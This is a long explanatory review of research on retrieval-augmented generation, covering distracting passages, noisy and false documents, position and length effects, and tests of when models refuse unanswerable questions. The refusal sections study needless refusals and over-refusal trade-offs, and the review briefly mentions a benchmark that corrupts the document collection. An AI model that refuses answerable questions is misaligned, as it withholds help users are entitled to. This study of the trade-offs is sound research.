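Suppose a model that sees only the Lund passage gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 10%. The passage then has a distracting effect of 0.9. If the model gives it 99% after seeing the barley passage, that passage scores 0.01. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. The score takes little compute because it needs only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", not a full reply.

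The score does not distinguish between a model misled by the passage and one that answers from memory or ignores the instruction. Falcon-3-3B often answered regardless of what the passage contained, so nearly every passage scored as distracting for it. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, because a model's general reluctance to decline affects all of those passages.

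They collected candidates by searching Wikipedia and also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distractor. Invented passages for the Norwick question show how the kinds differ.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Related topic: close to the question but without an answer | "Harriet Boyle's brother Edwin, an engineer, was born in Carrow." |
| Hypothetical: an imagined situation with a different answer | "Had Peter Lund won the commission, the library's architect would have been a native of Aldby." |
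| Negation: a wrong answer that the passage denies | "Contrary to a common belief, Harriet Boyle was not born in Aldby." |
| Modal statement: a wrong answer that the passage marks as uncertain | "Some local historians think that Harriet Boyle may have been born in Aldby." |

A reader who also has the gold passage should answer "Dunmere" in every case. The negated statement is true. But three of the passages put "Aldby" close to the words of the question, and a model that overlooks "had", "not" or "may" will read "Aldby" as an answer. Among the generated passages, modal statements had the highest distracting effect on average and related-topic passages the lowest.

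The top irrelevant passage from a search with reranking was the most distracting candidate more often than the passage from any other method, although for about 48% of the questions one of the other methods produced a more distracting one. The average distraction score fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and reranking raised it for irrelevant passages in the top few places. A passage that the retriever ranks highly because it looks like an answer can mislead the generator for the same reason. Reranking can still be worthwhile, since it also moves gold passages up the list, but the irrelevant passages left near the top of a good ranking are more distracting than those near the top of a poor one.

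Amiraz and colleagues also built a retriever that searches for distractors directly. It subtracts the correct answer's vector from the question's vector, so it searches for text about the question's subject but not the answer. The passages it found were less distracting on average than ordinary search results, but they added variety.

All these scores come from prompts without the gold passage. To test whether they predict harm when the evidence is present, the researchers paired the gold passage with one distractor for questions from Natural Questions, tried both orders and averaged the results.

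| Model | Accuracy with gold only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors reduced performance by 6 to 12 points, and weak ones by 0.5 to 5.4. The score therefore measures something that matters in ordinary use. The 70-billion-parameter model's performance fell the least, but a single passage still reduced it by almost 6 points.

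In one example, the gold passage dates the cartoon *One Piece*'s first broadcast on Cartoon Network to April 2005. The distractor, a real search result, describes a new English version that began there in September 2007, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date. In another, a generated passage mentions a film as the subject of "a popular misconception" about a song, and Falcon-3-3B gave that film as the answer.

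The models ranked the passages largely the same way by how distracting they were, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. This holds for the ranking, but the size of the effect can differ greatly between models. The passage about the misconception was a hard distractor for Falcon-3-3B, with a score of 1.00, and almost harmless for Llama-3.3-70B, with a score of 0.04. The researchers also trained models on hard distractors, with some success.

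### Similarity without help from memory

A model that remembers the answer from training can get a question right without picking the right passage. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, prevent this by writing a document with a placeholder for the key value and filling the placeholder with several values in turn. In one version of the Norwick collection, Boyle would come from Dunmere, and in another from Carrow. The right answer changes with the document, so the model can't rely on memory. Their main tests used three values for each question and averaged the scores.

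The benchmark has three levels of noise, based on how closely the added document's subject is related to the question's. For a question about the Norwick Library, weak noise might describe a football club, and moderate noise might describe the Norwick Museum. Hard noise describes the broader category that the subject belongs to, and may conflict with the specific fact. For example, it might say that the architects of Norwick's public buildings came from Aldby.

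Tan and colleagues kept the number of noise documents at five and changed only the mix of weak, moderate and hard ones. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.3% when all five were weak and 80.8% when one was weak, three were moderate and one was hard. Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%. The losses were smaller on the English version, at 4.3 points for the 7B model and 1.7 for the 72B model. The number of documents stayed the same, so added length cannot explain these losses.

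Besides model size, reasoning before answering can also help. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 90.6% on the English filtering questions with reasoning and 84.0% without it. Some points are lost for reasons other than distraction. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4 models tended to shorten dates to the month and year, even when the document gave the day, and so lost points for answers taken from the right passage.

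### True distractors and false documents

A distractor can be accurate, like the Lund passage, and still mislead a model that applies it to the wrong architect. A false document is a different hazard because it can contradict the gold evidence directly, and a model with no other information may be unable to tell which is right. Some benchmarks nevertheless call both kinds of document noise.

*Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses four types of noise. "Distracting" noise is a copy of the gold passage with the crucial fact changed, for example to say that Harriet Boyle was born in Aldby. "Low quality" noise consists of passages on the subject with altered facts, little content or broken formatting. "Inconsequential" noise comes from paragraphs near the gold passage that are true but do not contain the answer, so it is the closest of the four to a distractor in the usual sense.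 "Irrelevant" noise comes from pages about other questions.

Each prompt contained ten documents, and the researchers replaced more and more of the gold ones with a mixture of noise. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table gives the scores (out of 100) on single-hop questions.

| Share of noise | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| 50% | 73.9 | 75.0 | 79.8 |
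| 70% | 59.9 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| 90% | 44.9 | 58.8 | 52.2 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 28.9 | 14.2 |
| No documents at all | 36.8 | 54.8 | 41.2 |

Zhang and colleagues describe 50% noise as a threshold beyond which accuracy collapses. Accuracy does fall more steeply beyond that point, although the two larger models held up better than the small one until noise reached 70%. When every document was noise, all three models did worse than with no documents, so the noise kept the models from using knowledge they had.

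The mixtures do not isolate the effect of adding noise, however, because each increase in noise also removes repetitions of the right answer. The gold documents are reworded copies of the same evidence, so a prompt with 50% noise has five copies and one with 90% has one. The tests of one noise type at a time are more informative. In these, the altered copies did the most damage and irrelevant pages the least, and with any type other than the altered copies, the severe fall came only at around 90% noise. The altered copies therefore probably explain much of the early collapse, although mixtures also did somewhat more harm than single types.

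*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares true and false passages on the same questions. It contains 959 multiple-choice questions, each with a gold statement and two misleading ones. For a question about California's minimum wage in January 2015, the gold statement gives the 2015 figure. The "out-of-scope" statement gives the 2016 figure, correctly labelled, while the false statement gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. Both misleading statements point to the same wrong option, and the model can also choose "Insufficient information".

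The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only questions that each model could answer without any documents. These are the average shares of questions on which the models switched to the wrong option.

| Added statement | Without gold evidence | With gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True but out of scope | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

Gold evidence removed almost all the harm from true statements about something else, but false statements still misled the models about a fifth of the time on average. That rate depended strongly on which statement came first.

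The 0.9% is surprisingly low compared with the losses of 6 to 12 points from hard distractors in Amiraz and colleagues' experiment. Several differences between the two tests could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used single statements that explicitly named the year, place or person, which they suspect makes the mismatch easier to notice than in real documents. Their model only had to choose a letter, and they kept only questions it could already answer. Amiraz and colleagues used longer passages, chosen because they were distracting, and had the models write their own answers.

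Even with those labels, the models correctly rejected only 62.4% of out-of-scope statements when Wang and colleagues asked them separately whether each statement applied to the question. When a model had rejected a statement but had no gold evidence, it still chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time. The judgement and the answer came from separate prompts, though, so the model may not have made the same judgement while answering.

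### Whether prior knowledge protects a model

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for its conclusion that strong parametric knowledge, meaning what a model knows without retrieval, makes a system less sensitive to irrelevant text. The experiment added ten random documents from the same collection to the ten that each system had retrieved. Accuracy held up on ODEX, a set of programming questions. It fell sharply for most systems on DialFact, which tests claims made in conversations, and on LCA, which asks about a large body of computer code. Without documents, Llama-3.1-8B could answer 88% of the ODEX questions, compared with 47% for DialFact and 21% for LCA.

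Three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and the results have another possible explanation. Even without noise, retrieval had not helped on ODEX, where a basic RAG system scored 86%, but it had raised accuracy from 21% to 76% on LCA and from 47% to 72% on DialFact. Noise may have done little harm on ODEX because the model was relying on memory rather than the documents. That would not reassure someone who wants answers from a particular set of files.

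The MisleadQA results also show that this protection is limited, because a model that knows a fact can still defer to a document that seems to contradict it. The models had answered every question in that comparison correctly from memory, yet a true statement about the wrong year or place changed the answer in 29.3% of cases. OLMo-2-13B raised this figure with a rate of 72.8%, but the other five models still averaged 20.6%. The protection was much stronger when the prompt also contained the gold statement.

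### A finding of high robustness

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3, on 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages from real searches of Wikipedia. All the models scored above 80% on three measures of robustness, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. The researchers argue that earlier studies exaggerated the problem by using artificial documents.

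Their main measure is the no-degradation rate. It compares each answer that the model gives with retrieved documents to its answer without any:

no-degradation rate = trials in which retrieval did not make the result worse / all trials

| Without documents | With retrieved documents | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No degradation |
| Wrong | Right | No degradation |
| Wrong | Wrong | No degradation |
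| Right | Wrong | Degradation |

The no-degradation rate counts three of the four outcomes as successes, including the one where the model is wrong both without and with documents. Suppose a model has never heard of Harriet Boyle. It would answer the Norwick question correctly from the gold passages alone, but adding the Lund passage leads it to answer "Aldby". A distractor experiment counts this as a loss, while the no-degradation rate counts it as a success because the model would also have been wrong without documents.

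The other two measures have a similar limitation. Retrieval size robustness checks that an answer is no worse than those the model gave with fewer documents, so a question the model always gets wrong passes. Retrieval order robustness checks whether rearranging the documents changes the result, so a model that is always wrong counts as perfectly consistent. These measures help in deciding whether to use retrieval, but they do not show how much better the model would do without the distractors.

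The same model can easily produce both kinds of result. For example, a model might correctly answer 40 of 100 questions without documents, 80 with gold evidence alone, and 70 with real search results that contain the gold evidence and some distractors. If it gets 5 of the original 40 wrong when given the search results, its no-degradation rate is 95% and its distractor loss is 10 points.

The measure also favours weaker models, which have fewer correct answers to lose. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was more robust than the 70B version, although the larger model answered more questions correctly. Averages can also hide losses on individual questions. Mistral Large did worse overall with retrieval than without, and its performance fell on about 14% of the questions. Mistral Large and o3-mini would each have gained about 12 points if they had never lost a right answer.

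Researchers still disagree about how harmful ordinary search results are. Cao and colleagues advise developers not to worry much about the number or order of documents, since most models improved on average with more documents. But Amiraz and colleagues found their worst distractors among real search results, so artificial documents cannot fully explain the earlier losses. More documents can add both missing evidence and new distractors, and average performance improves when the evidence helps more than the distractors hurt. When the gold passage has already been retrieved, there is no missing evidence to add, so extra documents only do harm.

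### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used small open models or commercial ones from 2024 and early 2025. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic design with gpt-5-mini, gemini-3.5-flash and grok-4.3. They asked 270 questions about long reports, manuals and papers, and added either distractors or random documents, each 10 to 40 pages long. The distractors covered a similar subject but did not contain the answer. The random documents were distractors from other questions, which kept the lengths roughly equal.

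| Model | Source only | 2 distractors | 2 random | 4 distractors | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

The losses are small given that adding four documents lengthened the typical prompt from 35 pages to more than 120. Only gpt-5-mini did consistently worse with distractors than with random documents, by 3.0 points with two and 4.1 with four. Gemini's accuracy barely fell, and Grok's fell mainly with four distractors. Adding two random documents changed gpt-5-mini's accuracy by only 0.4 points, or one question, so there is no sign here of the improvement that random text gave some of the older models.

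Differences of this size should be treated with caution because Luo and colleagues ran each condition once, and the distractors were slightly longer than the random documents. Their prompt also allowed the model to reply "Not answerable", which the judge counted as wrong, so some of the loss may come from false refusals rather than facts taken from the wrong document. The selection of models favoured cheaper ones, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

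False documents remain a larger threat. *RAGStress* (2026) corrupted the collection behind a set of multiple-choice questions and gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, the top five search results without warning them that anything might be wrong. The main effects on accuracy ranged from 10 to 71 percentage points. These figures reflect damage to the source material, so they are not comparable to losses from adding distractors to intact gold evidence. Careful reading can let a generator ignore a passage about Peter Lund, but it will not alone reveal that someone has changed Harriet Boyle's birthplace.

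## Experiments on the number, length and position of documents

Adding distractors to a prompt changes its length and layout as well as its content. Suppose an experimenter adds 18 passages about other architects to the two about Harriet Boyle. The model then has ten times as many documents to compare, a much longer prompt and, depending on the order, a lot of text between the mention of Boyle's birthplace and the question. If it now answers "Aldby", any of these changes could be the cause. Several research groups have tried to vary one of them while holding the others constant.

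### Position

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and the others were search results that did not. They changed only the position of the answering passage. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% with the answering passage alone and 56.1% with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answering passage in the worst position, it scored lower than with no passages at all.

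The comparison between positions isolates the effect of position, because only the order of the documents changed. Each extra document in the 20- and 30-document prompts added both length and a distractor, so comparing them with the 10-document prompts can't separate those two effects.

Newer models show a much smaller position effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answering document at five positions among 20 and measured the gap between the best position and the worst. In English the gap was 6.8 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. It was often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Most models still had a U-shaped curve. But 2.1 points is about ten of the 500 questions, and chance alone will usually produce a small gap between the best and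 worst of five scores.

The newer test was also easier in one respect, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random, while Liu and colleagues used search results that resembled the question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier documents rather than better models.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, offer evidence that the effect of position depends on the surrounding text. They put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and varied the filler around it. With 8,000 tokens of Wikipedia and news text, moving the problem changed accuracy by at most 4 points in five models. When the filler was other unanswered mathematics problems, four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, lost 16 to 56 points with the problem in the middle. Among the original five models, 76%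 of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end.

These losses probably overstate the risk for RAG, where the question normally stays in a fixed place and only the documents move. The experiment moved the question itself, so a model could fail by solving the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues accept that distraction by similar questions might explain the result.

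It is unclear whether training can remove the weakness. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it mathematically from the transformer, the architecture behind these models, and reports that the dip in the middle deepened over the first 100 training steps of a small Qwen model. By contrast, *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that facts in the middle of a prompt became substantially easier for Hunyuan-A13B to reproduce during additional training on long texts. Both results can be right, since 100 steps is a tiny part of training and a model may later learn to compensate for a bias in its architecture.

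### Length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer prompt hurts performance even when the model can find all the information it needs. They split each problem into a block of evidence and a question, then inserted padding. The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing code (HumanEval).

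A separate run tested whether the model could still find the evidence by telling it to copy the evidence and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B copied both perfectly for 97% of the MMLU problems, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2 points.

That padding consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced them with blank spaces, and then with masked tokens. The model's attention skips masked tokens, but they still occupy positions, so the evidence remains 30,000 places from the question. In another test, they put the spaces before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question. The table gives Llama's losses in percentage points with 30,000 tokens of padding.

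| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays in between | Spaces in between | Masked tokens in between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

(Accuracy without padding varied by up to about 2 points between runs.)

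The paper's headline range of losses, 13.9% to 85%, comes from the tests with essays. Mistral-7B, the other small open model, lost 13.9% on MMLU with 7,500 tokens, and Llama lost 85% on adding numbers. When blank spaces separated the evidence from the question, the two models' scores still fell by 7 to 48 points at 30,000 tokens, so much of the loss remained without any text to mislead them.

The distance between the evidence and the question explains part of the loss. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced Llama's loss on adding numbers from 48 points to 20, although it made almost no difference on MMLU. The masked test removes distraction but keeps this distance, and the adjacent test still makes the model process thousands of spaces, so "length alone" slightly overstates what the experiments show. Du and colleagues suggest that training biases models towards the positions they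 encountered most.

The three commercial models were mostly far more robust. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 67.6 points on MMLU but no more than 6 on the other tasks. Claude's results need caution because the paper prints identical figures for adding numbers and for coding, probably by mistake. Du and colleagues did not run the copying test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite the evidence, so they showed near-perfect retrieval only for the two small models.

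### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues' remedy uses two prompts. The first contains the full text and an instruction to copy out the relevant parts. The second contains only the copied parts and the question, so the model answers from a short prompt.

With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark, GPT-4o's largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4%, at 32,000 tokens. It gained nothing on the easier task at 128,000 tokens.

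Shortening the prompt may not be the only reason for these gains. Mistral improved from 70.6% to 76.2% even without padding, and on RULER the copying step also removes distractors. The method depends on the model copying the right passages. If it copies the passage about Peter Lund and omits the one about Boyle's birth, the second prompt will not contain the answer. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the open models because copying errors pushed their accuracy below the baseline.

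### Shortening prompts for current models

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, instead shortened long prompts. One of the benchmarks, BABILong, hides simple facts about people and objects in text from books. Arjmandi cut each prompt to a quarter of its length, either by removing only book text or by removing the middle regardless of its content.

When only book text was removed, the scores of GPT-5.5 (93.3% to 95.0%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (72.5% to 73.3%) did not change significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 32.5% to 42.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 19.6% to 27.9%. Cutting out the middle of the prompt reduced GPT-5.5's score from 92.1% to 30.8% because fewer than 1% of the shortened prompts still contained all the facts, so an experiment that shortens prompts this way mainly measures the effect of losing evidence.

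Filler may have hurt Opus's accuracy despite the flat result. On one type of question, Opus answered 18 of 20 correctly without filler and 8 of 20 with 32,000-token prompts. Cutting those prompts to a quarter of their length left it at 7 of 20, so the remaining filler may have been enough to cause the errors. The samples are small, and the scoring required an exact match on the first line of the reply, which could also have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format.

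### Number of documents

Many short documents may be harder to use than a few long ones of the same total length. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, tested this with MuSiQue, where each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which contain the evidence. They removed distractors in stages and extended the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages. This kept the total length constant and the evidence in roughly the same position.

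Most models did worse with more documents, by up to 10% on MuSiQue and up to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop benchmark. Qwen2.5 was largely unaffected. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B on MuSiQue, grouped by prompt length. Scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between a reply and the answer key, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Tokens in prompt | 2–4 documents | 8 documents | 10 documents | 15 documents | 20 documents |
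|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Scores fall from left to right even though the length stays the same, most clearly in the two middle rows. They also fall from top to bottom, but each row contains different questions, and the questions with longer documents may be harder.

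The design controls length and position well, but it does not fully separate the number of documents from their content. The retriever selected the distractors because they resembled the question, while the replacement text was simply adjacent to a paragraph that was kept. The versions with fewer documents may therefore have contained fewer plausible wrong answers. The prompt also let models declare a question unanswerable, so false refusals could account for some of the drop in performance.

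When Levy and colleagues used random paragraphs instead of related ones, the large models improved with more documents on MuSiQue but got much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They suggest that the evidence in 2WikiMultiHopQA is so short, about two sentences per passage, that models benefit from related text even when it lacks the answer. If so, replacing related passages with random ones removes useful background as well as distraction.

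### Typical errors in long prompts

In *U-NIAH*, Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2025) classified the errors models make when they have all the evidence but fail to use it. Accuracy figures do not show what goes wrong in these cases. The tests used mostly invented facts about a school of magic, which models could not know from training. The researchers hid these facts in long texts, ran a retriever and examined the wrong answers that four Llama and Qwen models gave when the retriever had found every fact.

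Leaving facts out was the most common error. When a question required 15 facts, 86.9% of errors were omissions alone, but when it required three, 51% of errors involved an invented item, sometimes alongside an omission. The models also rejected correct answers. One response listed the right pizza ingredients (prosciutto, goat cheese and figs) and then labeled them a mistake because they are not typical toppings.

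Omissions and inventions both increased with the share of retrieved chunks that contained none of the facts. Omissions rose by about a third when this share exceeded 44%, and inventions rose more than fourfold when it exceeded 97% in very long prompts. Xiong and colleagues chose these thresholds after seeing the results, so the thresholds are rough descriptions of one dataset. They raised the share of irrelevant chunks by retrieving more chunks, which also lengthened the prompt.

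Retrieving more chunks still helped in some cases. In the longest prompts, answers to questions that required seven facts scored 7.20 out of 10 with only the top-ranked chunks and 8.06 when chunks filled half the available space, probably because the larger selection included facts missing from the smaller one. Filling all the space reduced the score to 7.07.

The order of the chunks mattered mainly for small models. Putting the most relevant chunk next to the question, rather than first, reduced scores by 16.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.4% for Qwen2.5-72B. But Cuconasu and colleagues had found that small models did best when the gold passage was next to the question, so we can't safely recommend one order for every model.

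### Reading a distractor result

Comparing distractors with random documents shows how much of a loss comes from the distractors' resemblance to the question, but the result can depend on where the gold passage is. The table gives Llama 2's losses, in percentage points, when Cuconasu and colleagues added eight distractors or eight random documents. The last column is the difference between the two losses.

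| Position of gold passage | Loss with random documents | Loss with distractors | Loss from resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the question | 0.3 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Farthest from the question | 25.3 | 30.0 | 4.7 |

When the gold passage was next to the question, almost all of the loss in accuracy came from the distractors' resemblance to relevant text. When it was far away, distractors lowered accuracy more in total, but unrelated text caused most of the same loss. Distance and length had already made the model miss many answers, so it had fewer correct answers left to lose. The 4.7 points therefore do not mean that it had become better at ignoring distractors.

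Among the newer models that Luo and colleagues tested, resemblance accounted for most of gpt-5-mini's loss with four distractors. The model grok-4.3 lost 3.7 points with four random documents from unrelated questions and 6.2 with four distractors, so resemblance accounted for less than half of its loss.

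## Tests of refusal when the documents do not contain the answer

Refusal tests remove or damage the gold evidence, which distractor experiments leave in the prompt, and check whether the model declines to answer. In the Norwick example, a tester could delete the passage about Harriet Boyle's birth, and a model restricted to the remaining documents should then say it can't answer. The test also needs questions that can be answered from the documents, to catch needless refusals.

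### The first benchmarks

In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. People wrote those questions about the passage so that they would look answerable. Chen and colleagues later tried to pick out answerable questions by measuring how many of a question's words appear in the passage. This method scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect, when the unanswerable questions had nothing to do with the passage, but only 0.573, close to chance, when people had written them about the passage. A model could therefore do well on a test with off-topic documents just by matching words.

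Jiawei Chen, Lin and colleagues brought this kind of refusal test to RAG with the RGB benchmark, released in 2023. *MARO* (2026) describes RGB's "negative rejection" test as checking whether a system declines to answer when the retrieved documents lack the answer. RGB's other tests cover noisy documents, false documents and questions that need several documents.

UAEval4RAG, by Peng and colleagues, generates six kinds of unanswerable request for any document collection, including questions about news more recent than the collection. It scores answerable and unanswerable requests together. According to *MARO*'s summary of the results, changing a component of a RAG system shifts the balance between performance on answerable and unanswerable requests, so refusals depend on more than the choice of generator. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), combines 20 datasets covering six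 kinds of situation in which a model should abstain. It is less specific to RAG. For example, models must answer or abstain without retrieval on some questions whose answers changed after the models were trained.

### How retrieval changes refusals

Joren and colleagues compared how often models refused with and without retrieved documents.

| Model | Refused without documents | Refused with documents |
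|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this fall is desirable because retrieval supplies the answers to some of the questions. Judging the rest requires knowing how often the documents were sufficient. On MuSiQue, the multi-hop benchmark, the researchers' autorater rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of questions. On a similar mix, Claude's 52% would be about the right number of refusals, though not necessarily of the right questions. Gemini's 18.6% would mean that it answered at least 66% of the questions whose documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

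The models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these successes, but some correct answers remained after they excluded questions that a model could answer without documents. In those cases the documents often gave part of the answer and the model supplied a missing connection. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described this as a video game and mentioned that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but didn't connect the game to the Mickey Mouse series. Similarly, a passage saying that Harriet Boyle went to primary school in Dunmere would not establish her birthplace, but a model that guessed "Dunmere" from it could be right.

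A rule of refusing whenever the context is insufficient removes right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model receives 100 questions with insufficient context, gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and refuses 20. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and a refusal scores 0, the model scores 50 − 30*k*. Refusing all 100 questions would score 0, which is 20 points lower when *k* = 1 and 70 points higher when *k* = 4. The rule makes sense where errors are much worse than refusals, or where users need every answer to come from the documents. For other uses, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence instead of refusing every question with insufficient context.

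Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found in *DeclineCraft* that retrieval can also make models better at refusing. They built a test from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*, and the search system could use only the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. For 300 of the 1,000 questions, the answer was on a page created after that date. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

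The test covered 27 models, 13 of them both with and without reasoning before the answer, for a total of 40 configurations. One round of retrieval significantly raised the share of correct refusals in 38 of the 40, compared with no retrieval. For example, Llama 3.3 70B refused to answer when it had documents, but without them it invented a figure of 8 points for the copper armor, when the true value is 4.

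Joren and colleagues counted refusals over all questions, including those that the documents answered, while Thakur and colleagues counted correct refusals only on questions that no available document answered. Thakur and colleagues' questions also postdated the search collection and, as far as the researchers could establish, the models' training, so a model could rarely answer correctly from memory. Retrieval can expose a gap, since a list of every armor type except copper strongly suggests that something is missing. But text on the right subject can also make a model more likely to answer.

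More elaborate retrieval reduced the benefit. Giving the model ten passages per search instead of five lowered the average rate of correct refusals, and so did letting it trigger further rounds of retrieval. Adding query rewriting and reranking lowered the rate for all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested this way. This may be because better ranking brings up irrelevant passages that look more like answers, as Amiraz and colleagues found in their work on distractors.

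Some replies were neither refusals nor ordinary answers. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and so would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because an item missing from old documents may exist now. When they counted premise denials as refusals instead, their findings about retrieval held, but those about reasoning and release date changed. If a benchmark sorts replies only into answers and refusals, its results can depend on which group it puts premise denials in.

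### RefusalBench

Missing evidence is only one reason to refuse. Muhamed and colleagues designed RefusalBench to cover six kinds of defect.

| Defect | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A question about a bat's weight when the text mentions an animal and a baseball bat |
| Contradiction | Revenue of $10 million in one sentence and $12 million in another |
| Missing information | A question about the chief executive when the text covers only products |
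| False premise | A question about why a "Mars division" failed when the company has none |
| Wrong level of detail | A question about average income when the text gives two people's salaries |
| Non-factual question | A question about which painting is more beautiful when the text gives their sizes |

Each defect comes in three intensities. At low intensity, the defect is a minor complication and the model should still answer. At medium intensity, the defect is clear and the model should refuse. At high intensity, the defect is severe, often a logical paradox. The 18 combinations of defect and intensity contain 176 perturbations in all, each an instruction for altering a question or its context.

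Two of the defects, applied to the passage on Boyle's birth, show how the intensities differ.

| Intensity | Missing information | Contradiction | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Delete "the daughter of a stonemason" | Add: "An anonymous blog claims that Boyle was born in Aldby" | "Dunmere" |
| Medium | Replace "Dunmere" with "a small market town" | Add: "The national archive gives Boyle's birthplace as Carrow" | Refuse |
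| High | Replace the whole passage with one about barley | Add: "Boyle was not born in Dunmere" | Refuse |

At low intensity, the deleted phrase is irrelevant, and the blog is a weak source that contradicts an established one. At medium intensity, the archive is as credible as the original passage, so the model has no good basis for choosing either town.

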